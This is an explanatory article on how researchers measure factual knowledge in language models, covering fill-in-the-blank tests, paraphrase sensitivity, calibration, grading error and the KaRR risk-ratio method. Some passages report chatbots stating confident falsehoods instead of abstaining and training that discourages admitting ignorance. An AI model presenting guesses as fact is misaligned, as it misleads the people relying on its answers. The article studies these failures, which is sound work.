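# Measuring What Language Models Know: Statistical Assessment of Factual Knowledge and the Limits of Accuracy

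## What does it mean to say that a language model knows a fact?

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them factual questions, such as who wrote a book, when a treaty came into force or what a drug does. They often answer correctly even without a search engine. Knowledge assessment is the branch of research that tries to measure how many facts a model can supply from its parameters alone (the numbers set during training), and how reliably it does so. Researchers have not agreed on what it means for a model to "know" a fact, and their definitions differ enough that the same model can meet one and not another.

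### How an answer comes about

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole answer is calculated the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the text before it.

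The software can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same text should then produce the same continuation each time. Or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up in about 44 runs out of 100 and "that" in about 8. Because of sampling, a chatbot may give two different answers when asked the same question twice. Both answers are draws from the same distribution, so neither is more truly the model's answer than the other.

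A language model answers factual questions in the same way. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. If the prompt is "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a good model puts a high probability on "Charles" and then on "Darwin" without looking up the book in a catalogue. It does so because its training text contained many questions followed by their answers, and a lot about Darwin.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. The model learns facts as a by-product of predicting sentences such as "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf." Pretraining alone leaves a model poor at following instructions. When a user told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old,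 it produced a similar request about gravity. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses with the better one marked by people or another model, and finally on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

These later stages affect what a model will say about facts, sometimes for the worse. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a preference pair for the question "What is malaria?" The better-rated response gives a definition from a public health page, and the worse-rated one is "I don't know what malaria is." Training on this pair makes an admission of ignorance less likely, whether or not it teaches the model any facts. In another pair, the better-rated response falsely states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

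### Facts, prompts and graders

To test a model on many facts at once, researchers need the facts in a standard form. They usually use the fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (William Shakespeare, occupation, playwright). Public databases such as Wikidata hold very large numbers of triples. Because a model handles only text, the tester has to turn each triple into a prompt, such as "William Shakespeare's occupation is a", and see how the model continues it. The same triple can be tested in many ways, since Shakespeare has other names, the relation can be phrased differently, and "dramatist" would do as well as "playwright". *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can calculate the probability that a model generates the word "Shakespeare", but not the probability that it generates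 the entity behind all of Shakespeare's names.

Then a grader has to decide whether the response is correct. The grader may be a person, a rule that compares strings, or another language model. Rules take little compute but make silly mistakes. For example, if the reference answer is "New York City", a strict string match marks "NYC" wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the grader in *Inside-Out* for this reason.

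The simplest useful grading scheme marks each response as correct, wrong or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so abstentions count as failures. Suppose two models each get 100 questions. The first gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30, while the second gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the second made four times as many false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this three-way division and calls it deliberately simple. The division has no natural category for a response that begins "I would guess".

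### Shakespeare the boatman

Dong and colleagues tried two prompts on Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023 with about seven billion parameters. It generated "playwright" for "William Shakespeare's job" but "boatman" for "the job of Swan of Avon is", which uses a nickname for Shakespeare. In their other example, ChatGPT gave both playwright and teacher as Shakespeare's occupations, then answered "No" to "Is William Shakespeare a teacher?"

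Whether Alpaca-7B was accurate depends entirely on which prompt the tester happened to choose. Dong and colleagues therefore separate accuracy on a given prompt, which is a matter of yes or no, from reliability, which comes in degrees: how consistently a model gives the correct answer across wordings and samples of the same question. On a plain count, a model that answers correctly in 80 of 100 such trials has a reliability of 80% for that fact. (Their own measure is more elaborate, and compares the probability of the right answer with its probability when the prompt leaves out the subject or the relation.)

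The boatman example is ambiguous. A person who had never heard the nickname "the Swan of Avon" might guess that it meant someone who worked on a river, and still know what Shakespeare did for a living. The model, too, may have failed to recognize the nickname rather than lacked the fact about his job. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg", even though the longer sentence requires no extra fact. Any reliability score therefore depends on which wordings the tester decides to count as the same question, and a tester who includes obscure nicknames will get lower scores than one who uses only plain paraphrases.

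### Rival meanings of "knows"

In the loosest sense, a language model knows a fact if it gives the right answer once. Fierro and colleagues trace much of the research to a 2019 protocol called LAMA, which counts a model as knowing a fact if it fills in one blank correctly. This test is easy to run, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Dong and colleagues give the example of the actor Jean Marais, whose native language a model could identify as French just because his name looks French.

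A stricter meaning is that the model gives the right answer under every wording. Hardly any fact would meet this standard if taken literally, since sampling occasionally produces an improbable wrong answer. In practice, researchers sample many times and apply statistical tests to the results. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for the answer or answers that clearly lead the rest. If one answer leads, the model's knowledge is consistent; if several tie ahead of the others, it is conflicting; if no answer stands out, it is absent. They then check whether the correct answer is among the leaders, which yields five statuses. One of these is "consistent wrong", where a single false answer leads across paraphrases, so a tester still needs the reference answer to tell whether consistent knowledge is correct.

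Gekhman and colleagues object to judging knowledge by generated answers. Because the software picks one token at a time, it can produce a wrong answer even when the model assigns a higher probability to the right one. They propose instead that a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. The ranking can use the model's output probabilities or a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text). Using a probe introduces another meaning of "knows", in which the fact is encoded, or stored in the parameters, whether or not ordinary questions bring it out.

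Whether a model knows a fact can depend on which of these meanings we use, even when its probabilities stay the same. In an invented example, a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.30 under every wording and spreads the other 0.70 over forty other occupations, none above 0.05. Suppose for simplicity that each occupation is a single token. By ranking, the model knows the fact perfectly, because the right answer is more probable than any other. Greedy decoding gives the right answer every time, while sampling gives a wrong answer 70% of the time.

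In all these tests, the tester also chooses the fact. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead uses open prompts such as "Tell me everything you know about M.L. King" and checks the statements the model returns. On this approach, a model's knowledge is what it states when the prompt leaves the choice of facts open. None of these meanings seems to be the one true meaning, because they suit different purposes. Someone who relies on a chatbot's answer mostly needs reliability, while a researcher who hopes to draw more facts out of an existing model wants to find out what it encodes.

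### What philosophy adds

Philosophers have long argued over what separates knowing from merely being right. Fierro and colleagues worked out what five standard accounts of knowledge would require of a model, treating a "belief" as a statement to which the model assigns high confidence relative to the alternatives. One account defines knowledge as true belief that coheres with everything else the believer holds. Another requires a justification. A third requires that the belief come from a genuine aim at truth, and a fourth that it lead to correct predictions about related matters. The fifth treats knowledge as a basic concept that cannot be broken down. Applied crudely to a model, this account would mean that the model knows whatever it outputs, and they advise against using it.

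To show that the choice of account matters, they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals under the coherence account. It does know this under the justification account, because it could explain step by step why platypuses qualify despite lacking some of the usual features. The predictive account also counts this as knowledge, since the rule that mammals do not lay eggs holds most of the time.

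The coherence verdict seems too harsh. Many people would give the same answers, meaning "mammals don't lay eggs" as a rule with exceptions, and nobody would conclude that they don't know what a platypus is. Still, the exercise shows that a model can repeat a fact under any wording and get its consequences wrong, which paraphrase tests don't detect.

The same paper reports a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers answered no and 11% yes; among the computer scientists, 31% answered no and 34% yes. Those answers concern the models of 2024, but better models won't settle the part of the disagreement that comes from the definitions of knowledge. Researchers can still measure what models know without settling it. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, proposes judging a model's outputs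 as claims to knowledge, by whether the system has grounds for them, without attributing beliefs to it. Jurafsky and Martin likewise ask readers to treat words such as "knowledge" as shorthand.

### Confidence, stated and measured

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. Plausible but false statements that a model presents as true are called hallucinations. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) counts any answer that differs from the reference as a hallucination, so its rates are not comparable with those of a study that counts only confident errors. The narrower term "confident falsehood" means a false answer given without any expression of doubt.

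Confidence is useful when it matches how often a model is right, a property called calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain it through weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration describes a set of answers rather than a single one, and a model can be calibrated without its confidence being informative. Suppose one model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and another 100 at 50%, and gets 90 and 50 of them right. A second model answers the same 200 questions at 70% confidence and gets 140 right. Both are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, but the second model's confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

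"Confidence" can mean either stated confidence or measured certainty. Stated confidence is what the wording conveys, through phrases like "definitely", "I think" or "I'm 90% sure". Measured certainty is how concentrated the model's probabilities, or its repeated answers, are on one answer. The two can differ because the model generates a phrase like "90% sure" token by token, like the rest of its text, and nothing in that process forces the figure to equal the probability of the answer it accompanies.

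Suppose a model answers "Shakespeare was a boatman", but "boatman" appears in only 30 of 100 samples, with the rest scattered over other jobs. The answer is false and confidently worded, but its measured certainty is low, and asking again would probably reveal this by producing a different answer. Now suppose the model generates "I'm not sure, but perhaps a boatman" in 95 of 100 samples. Its measured certainty is high despite the doubtful wording. A reader who sees one response can judge the model's certainty only by its wording.

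In tests on real models, the confidence a model expresses in words is a weak guide to its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two across 30 models and ten tasks. For individual answers, the association was weak on average, though stronger on easier items. Instruction-tuned models often reported higher confidence and were worse calibrated. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that the confidence people attach to hedging words does not match the models' own confidence in the answers containing them. In multiple-choice tests, token probabilities were the best-calibrated signal, but ordinary chatbot users do not see them.

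## Why is one question per fact not enough?

LAMA, the protocol behind much of this research, tests each fact with one question. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Its main test covers 41 relations from Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts for each, and uses one fill-in-the-blank sentence per relation, such as "[person] was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank and scores a point if the right word comes first.

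The best model tested was BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 that fills blanks in a sentence instead of continuing it. It got 32.3% of the facts right, choosing from 21,000 words. Guessing at random would have scored close to zero, but always giving the most common answer for the relation, whatever the subject, would have scored 22.0%.

Petroni and colleagues knew that other wordings gave better or worse results, and argued that their score was therefore a lower bound on the model's knowledge. They compared the model to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing to a user who types "is-working-for". This argument accounts only for awkward wording, which can make the score too low by hiding a fact that the model could have supplied. Lucky guesses make the score too high, so 32.3% is not really a lower bound or an upper bound.

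### Better wordings, higher scores

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the lower bound by collecting new sentences for each relation. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both halves of a known fact, and they used software to translate existing sentences into German and back. The resulting collection is called LPAQA.

On BERT-base, a smaller version of the model, using the best single sentence for each relation raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%. A weighted mix of sentences, with weights tuned on separate facts, reached 39.6%. Changing one word in the sentence about an athlete's position, from "plays in" to "plays at", raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points.

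If a fact counted as known whenever any of the sentences worked, the score was 52.6%. This can overstate what the model knows, because more attempts also produce more lucky hits. Suppose a model knows nothing and has a 5% chance of guessing the right answer with each wording. With ten independent attempts, it would be right at least once for about 40% of the facts. Real attempts are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller, but adding wordings can never lower this kind of score.

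*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) instead measures whether a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a fact. Its test set, ParaRel, has 328 sentences for 38 relations, and experts wrote or checked all of them. One pair is "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". Consistency is the share of such pairs for which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong. To make the task easier, Elazar and colleagues let the model choose only among possible answers for the relation, so their accuracies are higher than LAMA's.

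BERT-large was right on 48.1% of facts with LAMA's original sentence, 65.7% with at least one wording, and 29.5% with every wording. The share of facts it is counted as knowing therefore depends on which wordings it must get right. Its answers agreed for 61.1% of pairs of wordings, but consistency alone isn't a sufficient measure, because always giving the most common answer is 100% consistent and only 23.1% accurate.

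### Right answers without knowledge

Rewording a question does little to expose a guess that is right under every wording. The Jean Marais example comes from a thought experiment in *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019). At a quiz, someone correctly says that Marais's native language was French. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the same person says "Italian". The person scores 50%, but the second answer makes you doubt that they knew the first. BERT-base gave the same two answers.

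Poerner and colleagues measured how much such clues helped by deleting the questions that contained them. They first removed questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. These made up 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Next they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggested, and dropped the question if the right answer was among its top three guesses. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second.

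The model may have known some of the deleted facts. It might associate the name Jean with French and also have learned that Marais spoke French. But Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a numerical representation of the person or thing, derived from Wikipedia, in place of the name. Deleting the questions lowered its score only slightly, from 29.1% to 28.2%. The deleted questions were therefore not much easier for a model that couldn't see the name, which suggests that the original model relied heavily on the names to answer them. The same pattern appears in many languages. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) gives examples of facts it classes as absent yet predictable, including, in Danish, that Pierre Blanchar's native language is French.

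A model can also guess correctly when the name gives no clue. Jiang and colleagues noticed that more than half of LAMA's native-language questions have the answer "French", so a model that always answers "French" gets most of them right. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a similar test in which every answer to a relation was equally common, and BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. On the new test, the five answers it gave most often for each relation still made up 52% of its responses, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions.

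They then blanked out the subject as well, leaving "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the model's answers correlated strongly with those it gave when it could see the subject. (The risk-ratio method of Dong and colleagues uses a comparison of this kind to correct for guessing.)

This casts doubt on some of the gains from better wordings. When the question was where someone had worked, "x used to work in y" got 11.0% right, while "x was born in y" got 40.3%, even though it is about birthplace. Cao and colleagues explain that the answers this second wording tends to produce happened to match the common answers in the test. But this doesn't explain all of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives every distinct answer equal weight, so that "French" counts for no more than "Malayalam". On this score, their weighted mix of wordings improved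 BERT-base from 22.8% to 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 on ordinary accuracy.

Tests of newer models have the same problem. In 2023, Luo and colleagues generated test questions automatically from knowledge graphs, which are databases of fact triples. This makes it easy to ask about many facts, but if most of the people in the graph are French, a model can score well on nationality questions by always answering "French". A test builder has to balance the answers or remove the guessable ones.

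### Wording, sampling and grading

When a model gets a question right once and wrong another time, the cause may be the wording, random sampling or the grader. An experiment can separate these by changing one and holding the others fixed. The tester can measure the effect of wording by rephrasing the question and using greedy decoding, which removes random sampling. Repeating one wording many times measures the effect of sampling, and having someone else regrade the same responses checks the grader.

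Many studies ask each wording of a question only once, with sampling switched on, so they can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of sampling. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), sampling alone produced 10–34% of the variance in outputs, though creative tasks presumably leave more room for chance than questions with one right answer.

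In an invented example, a tester asks in ten different wordings which network first aired *Homeland*, draws ten responses to each, and accepts only the single word "Showtime". Nine wordings get 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 6 and 2 correct responses, and the tenth gets none, so 72 of the 100 responses are correct. With only one wording and one response, the tester would have recorded just a success or a failure, and with the tenth wording it would always have been a failure.

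Statisticians can split the variance of these 100 results exactly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the formula to separate differences between questions from sampling noise, and it works equally well for wordings of one question:

total variance = variance between the wordings' success rates + average variance within a wording

A right-or-wrong result with success rate p has a variance of p × (1 − p), so the total is 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.202. A wording that succeeds 8 times in 10 has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and one that always or never succeeds has none. The average over the ten wordings is 0.090, which is the part due to sampling. The other 0.112 comes from differences between wordings. (Ten responses per wording give only a rough success rate, so the true wording part is probably nearer 0.10.)

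Now the tester reads the ten failures on the tenth wording. It had asked for a full sentence, and every response was "Homeland premiered on Showtime." The model was right each time, and the grading rule rejected the extra words. Grading the same responses by hand changes the picture:

| | Exact match | Graded by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 72 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Variance due to sampling | 0.090 | 0.090 |
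| Variance between wordings | 0.112 | 0.058 |

The grader caused about half of the apparent effect of wording. But the model still fails 8 times in 10 with the ninth wording, so its answers in that case do depend on how the tester asks.

Collecting more responses would not have exposed the bad scoring rule. As *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains, averaging over more wordings and repetitions reduces the noise from both, but the effect of the scoring method remains until the tester tries a different one. If the tester knows the grader's error rate, they can also correct the score for it.

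Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a full design of this kind on 13 models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages, avoiding answers that a model could easily guess, and tested each fact with four questions and eight sampled responses per question. A language model graded the responses as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other, and only the first two labels counted towards the score. A fact counted as known only if more than half of the responses with those two labels were correct on each of the four questions. By this rule, our *Homeland* fact would be unknown because of the ninth wording. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first. Wording is only part of the reason for these failures, because two of the four questions reverse the fact and ask for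 its subject.

### How sensitive are recent models to wording?

Models newer than BERT are also sensitive to wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave at least two different answers to an average of 15–30% of the questions when these were paraphrased. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are typically more robust to paraphrasing, but that gaps remain.

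Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid grading. They gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions, which varied details such as whether the answer options had letters or numbers. The usual automatic method for grading multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Graded this way on a science test, the small model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model graded its written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

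*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also finds that scores depend on how the answer options are phrased. Scoring each option by its best paraphrase narrowed the gap between English and Spanish results, even in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

Language models also grade somewhat inconsistently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models equivalent grading instructions in different words, and the majority verdicts matched on only 8 of 10 questions for one model and 7 of 10 for the other. But the test was tiny, and the models had to judge which response was better. Checking a short answer against a reference is easier, and Hua and colleagues found that human graders closely agreed with their model.

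So Hua and colleagues seem right about total scores, but rewording a question can still change whether a model answers it correctly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased the questions themselves, not just the instructions, and used greedy decoding. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Yet for 29.7% of the questions, the label its response received (correct, incorrect or not attempted) varied with the wording. Total accuracy hardly changed because some responses only switched between incorrect and not attempted, which doesn't affect accuracy, and the other changes largely cancelled out.

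Faulty paraphrases may explain a little of this. Human annotators judged that 92–98% of the pairs they checked meant exactly the same thing, but a question with several paraphrases is more likely to include a faulty one. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

The two studies look less opposed when we compare their results for the same model. Hua and colleagues had people grade GPT-4.1-mini on 50 SimpleQA questions, and for 88% of them, all 12 versions were right or all 12 were wrong. Faghih and colleagues found a single label for 82% of questions. But the model got only about 16% of SimpleQA right, so it never answers most of the stable questions correctly. A changing result on 12% of questions is therefore a lot compared with the 16% it seems to know.

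The effect of wording also depends on what the tester changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open models on six multiple-choice tests. In the worst case, typos and similar damage to words lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's score, with minimal reasoning, fell by 5.7. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made the questions easier by tidying their wording.

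Romanou and colleagues also split the variance, much as in the *Homeland* example, and found that changes to the prompt accounted for more than 25% of it in the commercial models and about half in most open ones. These are shares of the total variance, not failure rates, and the total can be small. A model that gets 95% of its answers right has a total variance of only 0.05, and a quarter of that is about 0.01. The shares are also upper limits, because each model ran only once per prompt and any sampling noise counts as an effect of the prompt.

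Some testers deliberately look for difficult wordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instructs a model to make a question confusing without changing its meaning, for instance with double negatives or archaic language. Failures on such questions reveal weaknesses, but they don't show how often ordinary users will get a wrong answer. Rewording can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so *The Wording Effect* (2026) counts changes in both directions.

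Faghih and colleagues tried to use the helpful changes by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right. GPT-3.5's accuracy improved from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the model also abstained much less often, so its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which accuracy does not measure.

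## How does the risk-ratio method measure knowledge?

In 2023 Dong and colleagues proposed the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR), which tries to correct for awkward wordings that can make a model look ignorant and lucky guesses that can make it look well informed. It divides the probability that a model gives the right answer, taken over many wordings of the question, by the probability of the same answer when part of the question is missing.

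Medical researchers use risk ratios to compare people who had some exposure with people who did not. If 20% of the party guests who ate oysters fell ill, compared with 2% of those who didn't, the risk ratio is 10. In KaRR, mentioning the subject or the relation is the exposure, like eating the oysters, and giving the right answer is the outcome, like falling ill.

### Many names for one fact

A language model assigns probabilities to text, but a fact concerns people and things, which can go by many names. Dong and colleagues link text to facts with a graphical model, a diagram that records which quantities depend on which. A fact's subject, relation and object are hidden variables, and a tester can observe only text about them. A name such as "Swan of Avon", for Shakespeare, depends on the subject alone. A prompt such as "Shakespeare worked as a" depends on the subject and the relation, and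 a full statement of the fact depends on the object as well.

Write s for the subject, r for the relation, o for the object, and P(o|s,r) for the probability of the object given the subject and the relation. For each wording of the prompt, the tester adds up the probabilities of every name for the right answer, such as "playwright" and "dramatist". The tester then averages these sums over the wordings, with more weight on wordings that the model itself would be more likely to write. Here is an invented example:

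| Wording | Weight | "playwright" | "dramatist" | Weight × sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Shakespeare worked as a | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.198 |
| Shakespeare's occupation was | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.098 |
| The occupation of Swan of Avon was | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The last column adds up to 0.300, which is P(o|s,r). If the model never gave the right answer for "Swan of Avon", the total would fall only to 0.296. This partly answers the worry that obscure nicknames lower a score, but it also means that the boatman error, the paper's opening example of unreliability, would barely change the KaRR score.

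An average also can't show how consistent the answers are. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 under every wording, and another gives it 0.60 under half of the wordings (by weight) and zero under the rest. P(o|s,r) is 0.30 for both. Dong and colleagues define reliability as consistency across wordings, but their formula would not distinguish between these two models.

### Dividing by the guesses

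A probability of 0.30 means little until we know how often the model would produce "playwright" anyway. KaRR uses two baselines for this. P(o|s) is the average probability of the answer when the prompt names Shakespeare but expresses some other relation, as in "Shakespeare married a". P(o|r) is the average when the prompt asks for an occupation but names someone else, as in "Thomas Edison worked as a". Each baseline gives a ratio, and KaRR is their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

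relation ratio = P(o|s,r) / P(o|s)

subject ratio = P(o|s,r) / P(o|r)

KaRR = √(relation ratio × subject ratio)

The relation ratio measures how much it helps to specify what is being asked, and the subject ratio measures how much it helps to specify whom the question is about. If both ratios are 1, the model's answer does not depend on the question.

The result can be any positive number. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its KaRR exceeds 22, and a model's overall score is the percentage of tested facts above that threshold. They also built a simpler baseline, K-Prompts, which averages the probability of the right answer over randomly chosen prompts, divides by nothing, and counts a fact as known above 0.13. The two methods can disagree sharply, as these invented facts show:

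| | Shakespeare, occupation, playwright | An obscure engineer's employer | Jean Marais, native language, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(o\|s,r) | 0.30 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| P(o\|s) | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| P(o\|r) | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Relation ratio | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Subject ratio | 150 | 40 | 10 |
| KaRR | 67 | 28 | 14 |
| Known by KaRR? | yes | yes | no |
| Known by K-Prompts? | yes | no | yes |

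KaRR counts the fact as known even though the model names the engineer's employer in only 0.4% of samples. The model has learned something, since the right company is 20 to 40 times as likely as it would be without the full question, but the model's answers are still unreliable.

With Jean Marais the problem is reversed. The model is certain of the right answer and fails. No model could pass with these baselines, because a probability can't exceed 1. Putting the two ratios together gives

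KaRR = P(o|s,r) / √(P(o|s) × P(o|r)) ≤ 1 / √(P(o|s) × P(o|r))

With baselines of 0.05 and 0.10, the ceiling is 1/√0.005, or about 14. A fact can pass only if the square root of the product of its two baselines is below 1/22, or about 0.045. This excludes many facts whose answers come from a short list, such as a person's sex or the continent a country is on. If "male" has a probability of 0.5 for an average person, the other baseline must be below about 0.004.

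The method deliberately gives less credit for easy answers, because getting "French" right is weak evidence of knowledge if "French" was likely anyway. But with a fixed threshold on the ratio, an answer that was already likely enough can never pass, even if the model knows the fact. A tester who doesn't calculate the highest possible ratio will mistake this failure for ignorance.

Dong and colleagues also interpret their ratio causally. Statisticians often measure the effect of a treatment by subtraction, here P(o|s,r) − P(o|s), and they argue that dividing instead changes only where one sets the threshold. The engineer and Marais in the table are a counterexample. Both have a relation ratio of 20, but their differences are 0.0038 and 0.95, so a threshold on the difference can separate the two facts and no threshold on the ratio can.

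### Guesses that the baselines miss

In principle, the baselines average over every relation and every subject. That would take too long, so the software samples four by default. Dong and colleagues found that with fewer than four, the results correlated only weakly with human judgments, and that larger samples strengthened the correlation.

Four is still a small number to average. Suppose that for the Shakespeare fact the software draws four people who never wrote a play, and the model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.002 for each. If one of the four were instead Christopher Marlowe, for whom the model gives "playwright" 0.30, the baseline would rise from 0.002 to 0.077, the subject ratio would fall from 150 to about 4, and KaRR would fall from 67 to 11. The method would then no longer count the same model as knowing Shakespeare's occupation.

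The method can also mistake a guess based on a person's name for knowledge. Suppose the model knows nothing about an invented person with a Finnish-sounding name. Asked for her native language, it gives "Finnish" a probability of 0.8. It gives the word a probability of 0.02 on other questions about her, and 0.005 when asked for other people's native language. The ratios are 40 and 160, and KaRR is 80. The guess passes easily because her name suggests "Finnish" mainly when the question is about language, and neither baseline combines her name with that question. For French speakers, the ceiling may block such guesses, but it would then block real knowledge too.

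The geometric mean also lets a high ratio offset a low one. If a model answers "playwright" with a probability of 0.30 whoever the person is, the subject ratio is 1. The model would still pass if the relation ratio exceeded 484 (22 × 22), which requires only that "playwright" be very unlikely after other kinds of prompts.

### Scores for 20 models

The facts in the main experiment came from T-REx, a collection of 11 million triples matched to Wikipedia abstracts. Dong and colleagues took up to 20 facts for each of 600 relations, 10,691 in all. They collected alternative names from Wikidata and produced 3,488 sentence templates, about six per relation. Two people checked the templates by hand. LAMA and ParaRel, the earlier fill-in-the-blank tests, covered about 40 relations.

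A KaRR score mostly describes relations that people rarely ask about. The 50 most common relations account for 90% of the facts in their source, but the test uses at most 20 facts per relation, so these 50 make up at most 1,000 of the 10,691 facts tested.

Dong and colleagues tested 20 models, including these nine. The last two columns give the percentage of facts that pass on one ratio alone, presumably with the same threshold.

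| Model | Parameters (billions) | KaRR score (%) | Subject ratio alone (%) | Relation ratio alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.12 | 9.57 | 4.30 | 31.90 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.56 | 12.27 | 12.12 | 30.38 |
| Falcon | 7 | 7.97 | 10.44 | 23.73 |
| LLaMA | 13 | 13.86 | 6.02 | 45.36 |
| Alpaca | 13 | 8.24 | 3.77 | 31.50 |
| Vicuna | 13 | 19.50 | 8.34 | 49.83 |
| WizardLM | 13 | 16.90 | 1.13 | 50.24 |
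| LLaMA | 65 | 14.56 | 6.98 | 44.80 |
| OPT | 175 | 23.06 | 19.89 | 42.31 |

The largest model, OPT-175B, scored highest, and larger models outscored smaller ones in the same family, though sometimes only slightly. LLaMA's score rose from 12.37% at 7 billion parameters to 14.56% at 65 billion.

Comparisons between families are harder to trust. The original GPT, with 0.12 billion parameters, outscored Falcon-7B, which is nearly 60 times as large, and LLaMA-65B was only about two points ahead of GPT2-XL. The small models may have known more about these unusual relations, but the method could also explain the results. A model's score depends on how low its baselines are as well as on how likely it is to answer correctly. If two models both give the right answer a probability of 0.30, and the second has baselines one-fifth as large, its KaRR will be five times as high. The models were also tested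 on slightly different names, because the software left out any name for the answer that contained words missing from a model's vocabulary.

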